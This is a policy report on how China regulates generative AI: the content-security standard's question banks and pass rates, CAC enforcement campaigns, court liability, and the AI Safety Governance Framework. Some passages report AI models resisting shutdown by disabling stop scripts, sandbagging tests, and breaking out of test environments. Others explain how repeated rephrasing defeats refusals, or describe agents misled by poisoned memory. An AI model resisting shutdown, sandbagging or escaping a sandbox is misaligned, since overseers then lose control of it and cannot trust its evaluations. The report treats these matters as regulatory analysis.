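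The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight violate "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or spreading harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

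The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks or loss of human control. A reviewer could perhaps apply four of the entries to a model that gives instructions for a weapon: endangering national security, promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health, and the general entry for other illegal content. This would depend on the reviewer, because the standard doesn't require any test questions about weapons or malware.

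Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that TC260, in its February 2024 document, told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive humans, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons. It gave no tests for any of these abilities. TC260 left the passage out of the draft it published three months later and didn't restore it in the final standard.

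The committee may have decided that these risks belonged elsewhere, since it later helped write a separate framework that covers them. But that framework is voluntary, while this standard supports a procedure that can stop a launch. The final standard does require useful security work, such as audits of the developer's code and regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These checks help protect a model from sabotage, but they don't measure what a user could do with it.

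### What a developer has to test

To prepare for the tests, a developer builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding and blocking forbidden content and updates it every week. The library only has to cover the 17 political and discrimination risks. The bank of at least 2,000 test questions must include at least 50 on each of those 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about politics or discrimination.

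Two further question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. One has questions it should refuse, and the other has questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive subject.

The standard then sets sample sizes and pass rates for the model and its training data:

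| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
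| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |

The standard defines the model's answers as its original output, before any other software has processed it. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to pass the main test just by adding a filter that deletes bad answers.

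Developers can hire an outside organisation to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost all developers ran the tests themselves. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use forbidden training data and conceal it. The officials' own tests provide some check on a model's answers, but it is much harder to find out what data a finished model was trained on.

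Some provincial offices demand more than the standard does. The technology company NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and reach a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the review sound difficult, but its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

### What a thousand questions can find

If a model fails on a proportion *p* of prompts, the probability that a test of *n* randomly chosen questions finds at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that affects one prompt in 100 is almost certain to appear in 1,000 questions, but one that affects one prompt in 10,000 has only a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing. Using all 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted bank raises that chance to 18.1 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 questions. A chatbot that answers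 ten million prompts a day would produce the same failure about 1,000 times a day.

A developer could still pass even if the test found the failure. The required pass rate is 90 per cent, so a sample of 1,000 answers can include 100 bad ones. One of those could be a working recipe for a nerve agent, and the standard would count it the same as an insult about someone's home province.

The test is much better at detecting common faults, and its sample is large enough to identify a model that is clearly worse than the standard allows. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 12 per cent of the questions has about a 3 per cent chance of passing, while one that does so for 8 per cent has about a 99 per cent chance. Sampling also suits most content problems because each bad answer usually does limited harm, and the developer can block more keywords after launch. With a frontier risk, one bad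 answer may be enough to cause the harm, and there may be no way to correct it afterwards.

The calculation also depends on prompts arriving at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. Someone who wants help with malware can use a program to keep rephrasing the request. If each attempt had an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, the attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts. A clever attacker would probably need far fewer, and could then publish a prompt that worked almost every time for anyone who used it, even if the model almost never failed in ordinary use.

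Developers can look for these tricks by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Bit Wise found that the draft standard did not require this, and gave a hypothetical example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests but answers a user who claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Real Chinese chatbots resist tricks this simple, partly because they usually end the conversation after a refusal. The final standard takes a small step towards red teaming by suggesting that developers train their models with questions that can provoke risky answers, but its pass rates still depend on samples from a prepared list.

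### What more than 6,000 records leave out

Qian's records run to November 2025 and combine the CAC's lists of models and applications with large developers' declarations under the deep synthesis rules. The data have some gaps and errors, which Qian acknowledges, but they still show what the system was designed to record.

The registry's most serious omission is new model versions, since it generally lists only model families. The deep synthesis declarations were supposed to track updates, but only a few developers submitted new ones in 2022 and 2023. New filings from frontier developers slowed in 2025 even though they were competing hard to improve their models, so anyone judging by filings could have concluded that the leading labs were becoming less active.

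The problem seems to have continued in September and October 2026, when the CAC recorded a change to just one of more than 1,200 filings. Its notice doesn't explain the change, which could have been as minor as a new company name. The law requires providers to report changes, but most new versions evidently don't lead to an entry in the public list.

The CAC may know more than it publishes. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with companies after a launch, as they do with social media platforms. Officials could use this contact to ask informally about new versions. The standard also calls for another safety assessment after an "important" update, but it doesn't define "important", and the company carries out the assessment itself. A lab that filed a modest chatbot in 2023 may therefore be able to offer a far more capable model today without another full review. Reviewing models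 again when their capabilities increase would be better for frontier safety.

Internal corporate systems, military research and services offered only abroad are also missing from the records. A Chinese lab can launch a product overseas while it waits for approval at home, so the CAC won't always review a model before the public first uses it. The review also makes the dates in the records about three months late, so they are less useful for following a fast-moving industry.

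### Whether the review builds skill or only trains censors

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) sees the system mainly as an extension of censorship. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design and operation of AI systems. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of the draft standard, similarly describes the standard's main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. If this is right, the CAC could review thousands of chatbots without getting any better at recognising a dangerous model.

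Much of the evidence supports this view. Checking what a chatbot says about Taiwan doesn't prepare an official to judge its advice on pathogens. The testing skills also differ. Content reviewers want to see the chatbot refuse, while someone testing for dangerous capabilities has to get past the refusals, give the model tools and time, and find out the most harmful things it can do.

But some of what the CAC has learned would be useful for frontier safety. Its officials regularly get access to unreleased models, ask companies for changes and wait for the results before they accept a filing. Many regulators would struggle to get this much cooperation from private companies. Five provinces also account for more than 80 per cent of the models and applications in Qian's data, so the CAC could reach most of the country's developers by training specialists in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu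 and Zhejiang.

The agency has also shown it can adapt the system. It turned a simple declaration into a pre-release review within about a year and a half, and after new rules in 2026 it now lists chatbots that imitate human companions separately. The standard's guidance on testing grew from four pages in the translated draft to 25 in the final version. More detailed guidance doesn't guarantee better tests, though, and CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements when companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

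The view that the review trains only censors is therefore mostly right about the CAC's expertise, but it understates the CAC's authority. If specialists wrote questions about pathogens and malware, the CAC could add them to the existing tests within months. It could also require a new filing for each major model from a frontier lab and let more small services use the easier registration procedure. Reviewers would then examine perhaps a few dozen important models each year, but they would still need outside experts to understand the results.

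Even the CAC's authority may be weaker over safety risks than over political content. Few officials will want to defend a company when the agency delays its chatbot for political reasons. A delay over a possible biological risk would be much easier to challenge, because experts might disagree about the danger and the ministries that promote AI could point to the economic cost.

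## How the rules are enforced

The CAC can stop a public chatbot before launch by not accepting its filing. After launch, it has to find breaches and punish them. Chinese authorities announced far more action over AI in 2026 than in 2025, but almost all of it concerned what people see online, such as faked videos, sexual content and missing labels.

### From a summons to a fine

The CAC or one of its local offices usually starts by summoning the company's managers and telling them what is wrong. It can then issue a rectification order, which requires the company to fix the problem, often with a warning or public criticism. If the company refuses or the breach is serious, officials can fine the company, suspend the service, have app stores remove it or shut it down.

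Removal from app stores was an enforcement tool before China had rules on generative AI. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes how ByteDance's news app Toutiao was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores in April 2018 for spreading inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its recommendation algorithm, and the authorities made it add human oversight. In 2023, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the generative AI rules took effect.

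Fines rose in January 2026, when an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect with a maximum of 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million), according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A company that fails to remove prohibited content can now be fined up to 500,000 yuan, which was the maximum under the old law. The fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. In the worst cases, the managers responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

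Even the new maximum fine of about US$1.5 million is trivial for a large company. ByteDance's revenue was reportedly about US$155 billion in 2024, so it takes in that much roughly every five minutes. The fine would matter more to a small lab, since it is nearly three times what MiniMax spent on rented computing to train M1. For either company, a month-long removal from app stores would probably be much worse. The privacy law allows far larger fines, up to 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue, and was one of the laws under which DiDi was fined US$1.2 billion.

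The rules written specifically for AI add little to the penalties in other laws. The CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version sets no fines and relies on other laws, warnings and suspension. Under the recommendation algorithm rules, a company that refuses to declare its algorithm can be fined at most 100,000 yuan. By comparison, Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to 5 million yuan to a company that completes the more demanding model filing.

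The amended Cybersecurity Law also has a new article on AI, which promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks. But AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on what the government should promote, and it creates no binding duties for developers. A lab therefore doesn't break the article by training a model that can write dangerous malware, and the higher fines apply to older duties, such as protecting networks and removing illegal content.

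### How a campaign runs

The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns, which are time-limited bursts of inspections and penalties. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes the 2026 AI campaign as the latest in an annual series called Qinglang, or "Clear and Bright". The series also covers subjects unrelated to AI.

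A campaign begins with a notice from Beijing. For a different 2026 campaign, against malicious stories about companies, the Central Cyberspace Administration's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) went to the Party cyberspace offices of every province and set a two-month period for the work. The provincial offices pass the task to platforms and lower offices, collect results and report them to Beijing. The CAC then publishes national totals with a few examples.

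The first national campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025 and lasted three months. It covered almost everyone in the industry, including model developers, app stores and the agencies that manage online performers, according to MLex's *China moves to clamp down on AI misuse in three-month campaign*. In Shanghai, the targets included apps that undress people in photographs, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

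The 2026 campaign began on 30 April and lasted four months. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation and "digital swill", the CAC's term for muddled, low-quality AI content, among its targets. The campaign also covered distorted versions of classic novels. The first phase dealt mainly with AI services themselves. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) includes missing model filings, weak safety reviews, unsafe training data and poor labelling among the targets. Officials also looked for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material for a model to learn from.

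Local offices had some freedom in how they carried this out. According to the CAC's report on the first phase, 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), Beijing combined companies' own checks with patrols and technical scans, while Jiangsu opened a special channel for public complaints. Guangdong used manual reviews, site visits and summonses. Zhejiang required companies to improve how their models judged meaning and to repeat tests frequently. In the second phase, Zhejiang also advised major platforms individually on how to comply.

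Companies did most of the removal. The CAC's first-phase total of more than 6 million items averages about 90,000 a day, far too many for officials to judge individually. The platforms' filters must have found most of them, and in its second-phase report the CAC credits platforms with larger databases of faces, voices and known violations. App stores also help enforce the rules. Huawei's store began checking whether generative AI apps had completed their filings, so a developer could lose access to customers without an official inspection.

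Enforcement through platforms suits a campaign because Beijing can tell a few large companies what to look for and expect results within weeks. Counting products also encourages officials to choose easy cases. An office that spends three months investigating one powerful model adds one product to its total, while another can add hundreds by having a platform delete crude chatbots. Beijing can count deleted videos as it counts factory closures in polluting industries, but deleting a video disrupts a company's business much less than closing a factory.

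### Enforcement actions in 2025 and 2026

The best-known action against a large AI company came two days before the 2026 campaign began. On 28 April the CAC announced that three ByteDance services had failed to label AI-generated content properly. They were the video editor Jianying, the image and video generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with AI characters. Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned, warned and penalised those responsible and ordered changes, without giving details of the penalties.

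Providers have had to add visible labels and embedded identifiers to AI-generated content since September 2025. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling rules. The CAC left local offices to issue the summonses, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026).

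Other actions were against users. The February 2026 figures in the table come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The May figure comes from OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written database entry that deserves more caution. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) covers the second phase of the campaign and reports that the operators of four major chatbots had tightened their review of training material and their limits on prohibited output. The Guangzhou news outlet 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) adds that regulators had pressed the operators to carry out self-inspections. The police cases come from Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), and the Alien Chat prosecution from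 Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a review by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners.

| Date | Agency | Target | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | CAC, first phase of the 2025 campaign | AI apps, agents and accounts | Undressing tools, cloned faces and voices, unregistered services and others | Action against 3,500 products and 3,700 accounts; 960,000 items removed |
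| April–June 2025 | CAC's Shanghai office | Platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD | As above | 2,700 agents and 820,000 posts removed; 1,400 accounts penalised |
| February 2026 | CAC | 13,421 accounts | Unlabelled or deceptive AI content | Penalties not specified; 543,000 items removed |
| 28 April 2026 | CAC and local offices | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Inadequate labelling | Summons, rectification order, warning and unspecified penalties |
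| May 2026 | Not specified | 98,000 accounts | Unlabelled AI content | Accounts removed |
| April–July 2026 | CAC, first phase of the 2026 campaign | AI products, accounts and datasets | Missing filings, weak review, data poisoning, missing labels | Action against 14,000 products and 26,000 accounts; 6 million items and nine open datasets removed |
| July–September 2026 | CAC, second phase | Websites, apps and accounts | False, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | Action against 2,400 sites and apps and 49,000 accounts; 5.61 million items removed |
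| August 2026 | Police | People in 14 rumour cases, several involving AI | Fabricated stories about companies | Mostly administrative penalties; one possible criminal charge |
| September 2026 | CAC | The chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie | Content harmful to minors | Order to inspect themselves and improve filters |
| 2026 | Prosecutors | Founder of the chatbot service Alien Chat | Pornographic output | Criminal prosecution |

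Four of the ten entries are about content and three are about labelling. The other three are broad campaign totals that combine missing filings with other breaches. None is only about privacy, although cloned faces and voices raise privacy problems. There is no documented case of a frontier lab being penalised because its model had a dangerous capability.

The totals overlap, so adding them would overstate enforcement. Shanghai's results are part of the 2025 national campaign, and the May account total may include accounts from February. Press reports can also confuse the phases. 羊城派 reports that 5.61 million items were removed since the 2026 campaign began, but the first phase alone removed more than 6 million.

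Shanghai's share of the 2025 total also looks odd. Its office reported 820,000 removals in mid-June, and a week later the CAC reported about 960,000 nationwide. Shanghai would then have made 85 per cent of China's removals, even though Weibo, Kuaishou and ByteDance are based in Beijing. Other provinces may have done very little, but more likely the offices counted different things or reported for different periods.

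The CAC's examples from the second phase are more consistent than its totals. By my count, they cover 23 social media accounts and four AI products, and all but a few concern fake, sexual, violent or otherwise unwanted content.

 The CAC replaced part of every name with asterisks, so outsiders can't easily find out who received a penalty or what it was.

The campaign came closest to a frontier risk in its praise for companies. The first-phase report credits MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added software to detect manipulated training data, and Zhipu had built a model to review conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through. These measures are useful, and the CAC evidently considers some cyber misuse part of its job. But it published no test results, and blocking an obvious request for a virus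 is much easier than stopping a skilled attacker.

### Strict rules and lenient regulators

Zhang argued in early 2024 that China's AI rules were less strict than foreign observers believed. The rules did little to protect the public, and their main purpose was to signal to companies and local governments that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. The state invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and was one of their biggest customers, so it had little reason to be tough on them. A weak economy and American export controls made it even more reluctant.

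Zhang made an exception for threats to the Party's control of public debate, which drove the early rules on algorithms. Other harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, had not yet threatened social or political stability. Zhang expected lenient regulation to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but warned that regulators could fall behind and leave the country open to accidents or even disasters.

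In *High Wire* (2024), Zhang explains why this leniency can end suddenly. Agencies hesitate to restrain an industry that the top leaders favour. When the leaders change their minds, agencies compete to show their loyalty and regulate too harshly. The leaders then relax enforcement again because of the damage to the economy.

The crackdown on internet platforms fits this account well. China's antimonopoly law took effect in 2008, but regulators largely left the platforms alone for over a decade. In November 2020, shortly after Ant Group's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities halted the company's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. In December the market regulator fined Alibaba 500,000 yuan for failing to report an acquisition. Four months later it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. The offences were different,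 but the regulator could have brought the larger case years earlier.

Zhang found that these cases moved far faster than any in Europe or the United States, partly because Chinese agencies face less judicial oversight. The crackdown also frightened investors away from consumer technology. It is strong evidence that Beijing has the authority to discipline even its richest companies when the leadership wants to. It reveals much less about regulators' expertise, since market share and share sales are easier to understand than the abilities of a new AI model.

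Chinese regulators were active in 2026, but their sanctions on large developers remained mild. The first phase of that year's campaign dealt with four times as many AI products as the first phase in 2025, though some of the increase must have come from the growth of AI and from the new labelling rules. ByteDance received a warning and penalties too small or too sensitive to announce, while the founder of a little-known companion app faced prosecution. However, a missing label is a fairly minor offence, and many regulators elsewhere would begin by ordering the company to fix it.

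Enforcement is therefore strict on content and comparatively lenient toward the companies that build the leading models. This fits Zhang's argument if officials see fake disaster videos as a threat to stability and powerful models as a national asset. A serious AI incident could change that view quickly. Judging by the platform crackdown, penalties might follow within months, but that could be too late to contain an open-weight model.

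### Compliance before punishment

Enforcement can be strong even when penalties are few. The CAC can delay a Chinese company's next product or remove its current one, so the company has good reason to comply before being ordered to. Pre-release review should also catch many problems that would otherwise lead to a fine. Yin and colleagues advise companies to keep records of their audits and staff training, because these can reduce their liability when inspectors arrive.

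The number of penalties doesn't measure how well the rules are enforced. Suppose there are 1,000 AI services. If inspectors check all of them and 1 per cent break the rules, they will find ten offenders. If they check only 20 and half of those break the rules, they will also find ten. The published total is the same in both cases, even though enforcement is far worse in the second, where 980 services go unchecked.

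The argument about early compliance is convincing for political content. Chinese chatbots avoid forbidden subjects even when no official is watching, and developers work hard to make sure they do. The argument is less convincing for labelling. ByteDance has plenty of lawyers and engineers, but three of its services were still breaking the labelling rules nearly eight months after the rules took effect. The 14,000 products in the first phase also suggest that many smaller developers either didn't know the rules or didn't expect anyone to enforce them.

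The filing standard requires no tests for dangerous capabilities, so companies have very little to comply with in this area. A lab may test for them because it is responsible or worried about its reputation. It is unlikely to do so for fear of a CAC penalty, since the CAC has never publicly penalised anyone for failing to test.

### The driver-assistance crash

Chinese regulators have been much firmer about AI in cars. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system switched on. The system detected an obstacle at roadworks and warned the driver, who took control. Seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, killing three university students.

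On 16 April MIIT called in representatives of almost 60 car companies and suppliers. It told them to test their driver-assistance systems thoroughly, explain the limits clearly and stop exaggerating what the cars could do. Companies could no longer advertise these systems as "autonomous driving", or use customers' cars to test new versions through remote software updates without approval. In September MIIT published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver assistance. Two days later the market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall nearly 117,000 SU7s because their driver-assistance system might not recognise or handle some extreme situations properly. Xiaomi could fix the cars with a software update.

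The crash was only part of the reason for this. MIIT and the market regulator had already tightened their rules on software updates in February, and some of the later measures were probably in preparation. Still, the meeting came within three weeks of the crash and affected the whole industry, including companies that Beijing was eager to promote.

Several things made the response easier. Everyone could see the harm, and Xiaomi had data on the car's speed and the system's warnings in the last seconds. The regulators already had the power to approve cars and order recalls, and employed people who understood vehicle safety. They could also reach every affected car, whereas a lab can't update the copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

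However, the regulators acted this strongly only after three people had died, and waiting for deaths would be much less acceptable with a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

The authorities also punish people who invent accidents. In August 2026 police publicised several cases in which people had falsely claimed that cars using driving systems had hit pedestrians or caused other crashes. One man in Yangzhou had said that a car with such a system hit a sanitation worker, and that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. False stories can damage a business. But outsiders usually can't check the police account, and drivers with a genuine complaint may become more careful about posting it. Regulators would then lose a useful source of information about small failures.

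### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Courts can also discipline AI companies, but Chinese judges have so far been cautious. In a case that became public in January 2026, a user asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When the user objected, the chatbot generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim.

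The court treated the chatbot as a service, so ordinary fault-based liability applied. The user had to show that the developer had been careless and that this had caused a loss. Under the stricter rules for defective products, the user wouldn't have needed to prove carelessness. The court found that the developer had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. It also ruled that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, since a chatbot can't make a legal commitment on its own.

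This is a sensible result for a harmless mistake about a campus, because a developer that had to pay for every false sentence could hardly offer a chatbot. Courts may also hold users responsible for what they do with the output, as China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported in July. The law is still developing, and the Supreme People's Court is preparing judicial policies on AI.

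Fault-based liability gives frontier labs only a weak reason to prevent rare disasters. The victim of a cyber attack would have to prove which model the attacker used, what the lab should have done differently, and that this would have prevented the attack. Each is hard to prove, and the lab holds most of the evidence. The victim would also struggle to show that the lab fell below an accepted standard of care, because Chinese regulators haven't set one for dangerous capabilities. If they did, liability could become much stricter without any change in the law, because a lab that skipped a required test would be easier to find at fault.

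### The missing records

There is no complete public record of AI inspections, refused filings or penalties in China. Agencies are supposed to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social influence, but they have a lot of discretion over which ones qualify. The CAC withheld the details of ByteDance's penalties and the full decision against DiDi.

The CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of its 2026 campaign. The most important missing figure is the number of products inspected, which would show how common violations were. The violation rate would be about 70% if the CAC inspected 20,000 products, but only about 1.4% if platforms scanned a million. It would also help to know how many of the 14,000 returned under another name and how many of the companies had been warned before.

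Outsiders can fill a few of these gaps. Anyone with a Chinese phone number can make a video in Jimeng and check whether it has a label, and researchers can repeat the test monthly to see whether the CAC's order had a lasting effect. Outsiders have no similar way to find out whether an official has ever privately asked a lab to hold back a dangerous model.

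## Who can assess dangerous capabilities, and with what authority

Several Chinese institutes now test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyber attack or explaining how to make a toxic chemical, but none of them can stop a release. The CAC can delay a release in practice, but the standard for its pre-release review mostly covers content and doesn't require these tests.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

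The AI Safety Governance Framework is the easiest place to follow the government's view of frontier risks. The standards committee TC260 has published it every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework is non-binding. It lists the risks of AI, suggests technical countermeasures, and advises developers, users and government departments.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted at the time that Version 1.0 already included frontier risks. TC260 warned that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. But these entries were short, and most of the document dealt with more ordinary problems such as biased data.

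*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as containing perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge useful for weapons. In it, TC260 proposed keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control.

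Because Chinese labs publish so many of their models, removing the data is more useful than a switch at the lab, which can't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen is harder to misuse, although a determined user could add some of the missing material later.

Sheehan and Singer also consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 worried that a flaw in a popular model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". As a countermeasure, it asked in one sentence for better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

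TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework now treats loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. It describes reports of models that refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them. In other reports, models recognised a test and deliberately did worse in it, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 says such behaviour makes safety tests less dependable. In the preface, it calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate, because humans may not be able to predict or control the result.

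The new version treats agents as a separate source of risk, with an appendix on managing them. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, use a tool that an attacker has altered, or act on false information planted in its memory. TC260 also distinguishes a criminal who directs a cyber attack in ordinary language from an agent that starts one by itself while doing a legitimate task. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called the attention to agents a structural shift because what an agent does online now affects the physical world.

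TC260 now admits that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer can't repair every copy. The framework also names prohibited conduct in downloading and using these models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of a state television programme. Because the framework is voluntary, the prohibition won't deter criminals, but a later regulation could copy it. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can't inspect their safety rules, a criticism that applies mostly to American labs.

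Versions 2.0 and 3.0 both grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This makes sense for a medical chatbot or a delivery robot. But a new frontier model that only its developers have used would score low on how widely it is used, and possibly on what it is used for, even if it were the most capable model in the country. Unless very high intelligence alone is enough to put a model in the top grade, the grading could miss such a model before its release, when a regulator can do the most about it.

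Parts of the framework may become binding. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its framework into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States would with its own voluntary guidance. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect in 2025. But labelling was already a priority for the CAC. TC260 had meanwhile dropped the passage on weapons and malware from its standard for chatbots, so frontier risks are still covered mainly in the framework, which companies don't have to follow.

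### Incidents, agents and the planned AI law

In September 2025 TC260 also published a guide to AI emergencies, which explains how to classify AI security incidents, grade their seriousness and respond to them. The guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. A company could still use it after the theft of a powerful model's weights, but would have to judge for itself how serious the theft was.

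Agents became a more urgent subject after the OpenClaw craze in early 2026. The national emergency response centre, CNCERT, wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. AI Safety in China reported that the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body, concentrated on testing the security of cloud providers' services. Cloud providers are a sensible place to start because a few companies can change the settings for a very large number of users. Separate guidelines on agents followed in May 2026.

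China still has no general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Two groups of scholars, one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, then each wrote a draft that included provisions on frontier safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reported that an updated expert draft in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers and required ethics reviews in more cases. Whistleblower protection could matter a great deal for frontier safety, because employees are among the few people who could tell a regulator about a dangerous model that their lab hasn't released.

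Later legislative plans used vaguer wording, which many people took as a sign that the law had stalled. Zhang Linghan disagreed in two newspaper essays, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarises. In Zhang's view, the approach was evolving, and legislators could update many laws instead of rushing to pass a single one. They could, for example, add assisted driving to the road traffic law. Updating existing laws works well when an AI risk clearly belongs under one of them, but it is less obvious which law should cover a model that deceives its testers.

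Courts are filling some of the gap. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion that keeps fault-based liability for generative AI. The official commentary says that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers and providers owe more care relative to its users. That should give the makers of agents a reason to test them, though a court can act only after someone is harmed and sues.

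Some powerful officials want faster legislation. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI was outpacing existing laws, and called for specific laws on its development and use, stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports the threats he listed, most of which come from hostile people: political rumours, foreign spies and AI-assisted cyber attacks. A law written mainly to counter these threats might do little about a lab's own accidents.

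### The institutes that test models

Dangerous-capability testing in China is spread over several institutes, most of them linked to the state:

| Institution | Position | Role in assessing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research academy under MIIT | Tests models, including coding models for cyber misuse; helps run the AIIA |
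| CNCERT | Emergency response centre under the CAC | Handles cyber incidents and warnings; helped publish Framework 2.0 |
| CAC data and technology support centre | Part of the CAC system | Helped draft Framework 3.0 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research laboratory | Tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research centre | Carries out safety evaluations |
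| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Founded in February 2025 under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Building the ability to evaluate models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of universities and institutes | Represents China abroad; runs no tests itself |

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it was closer to a coalition. Its founders announced it in Paris in February 2025, during an international AI summit, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. They credibly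 claim government support, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear.

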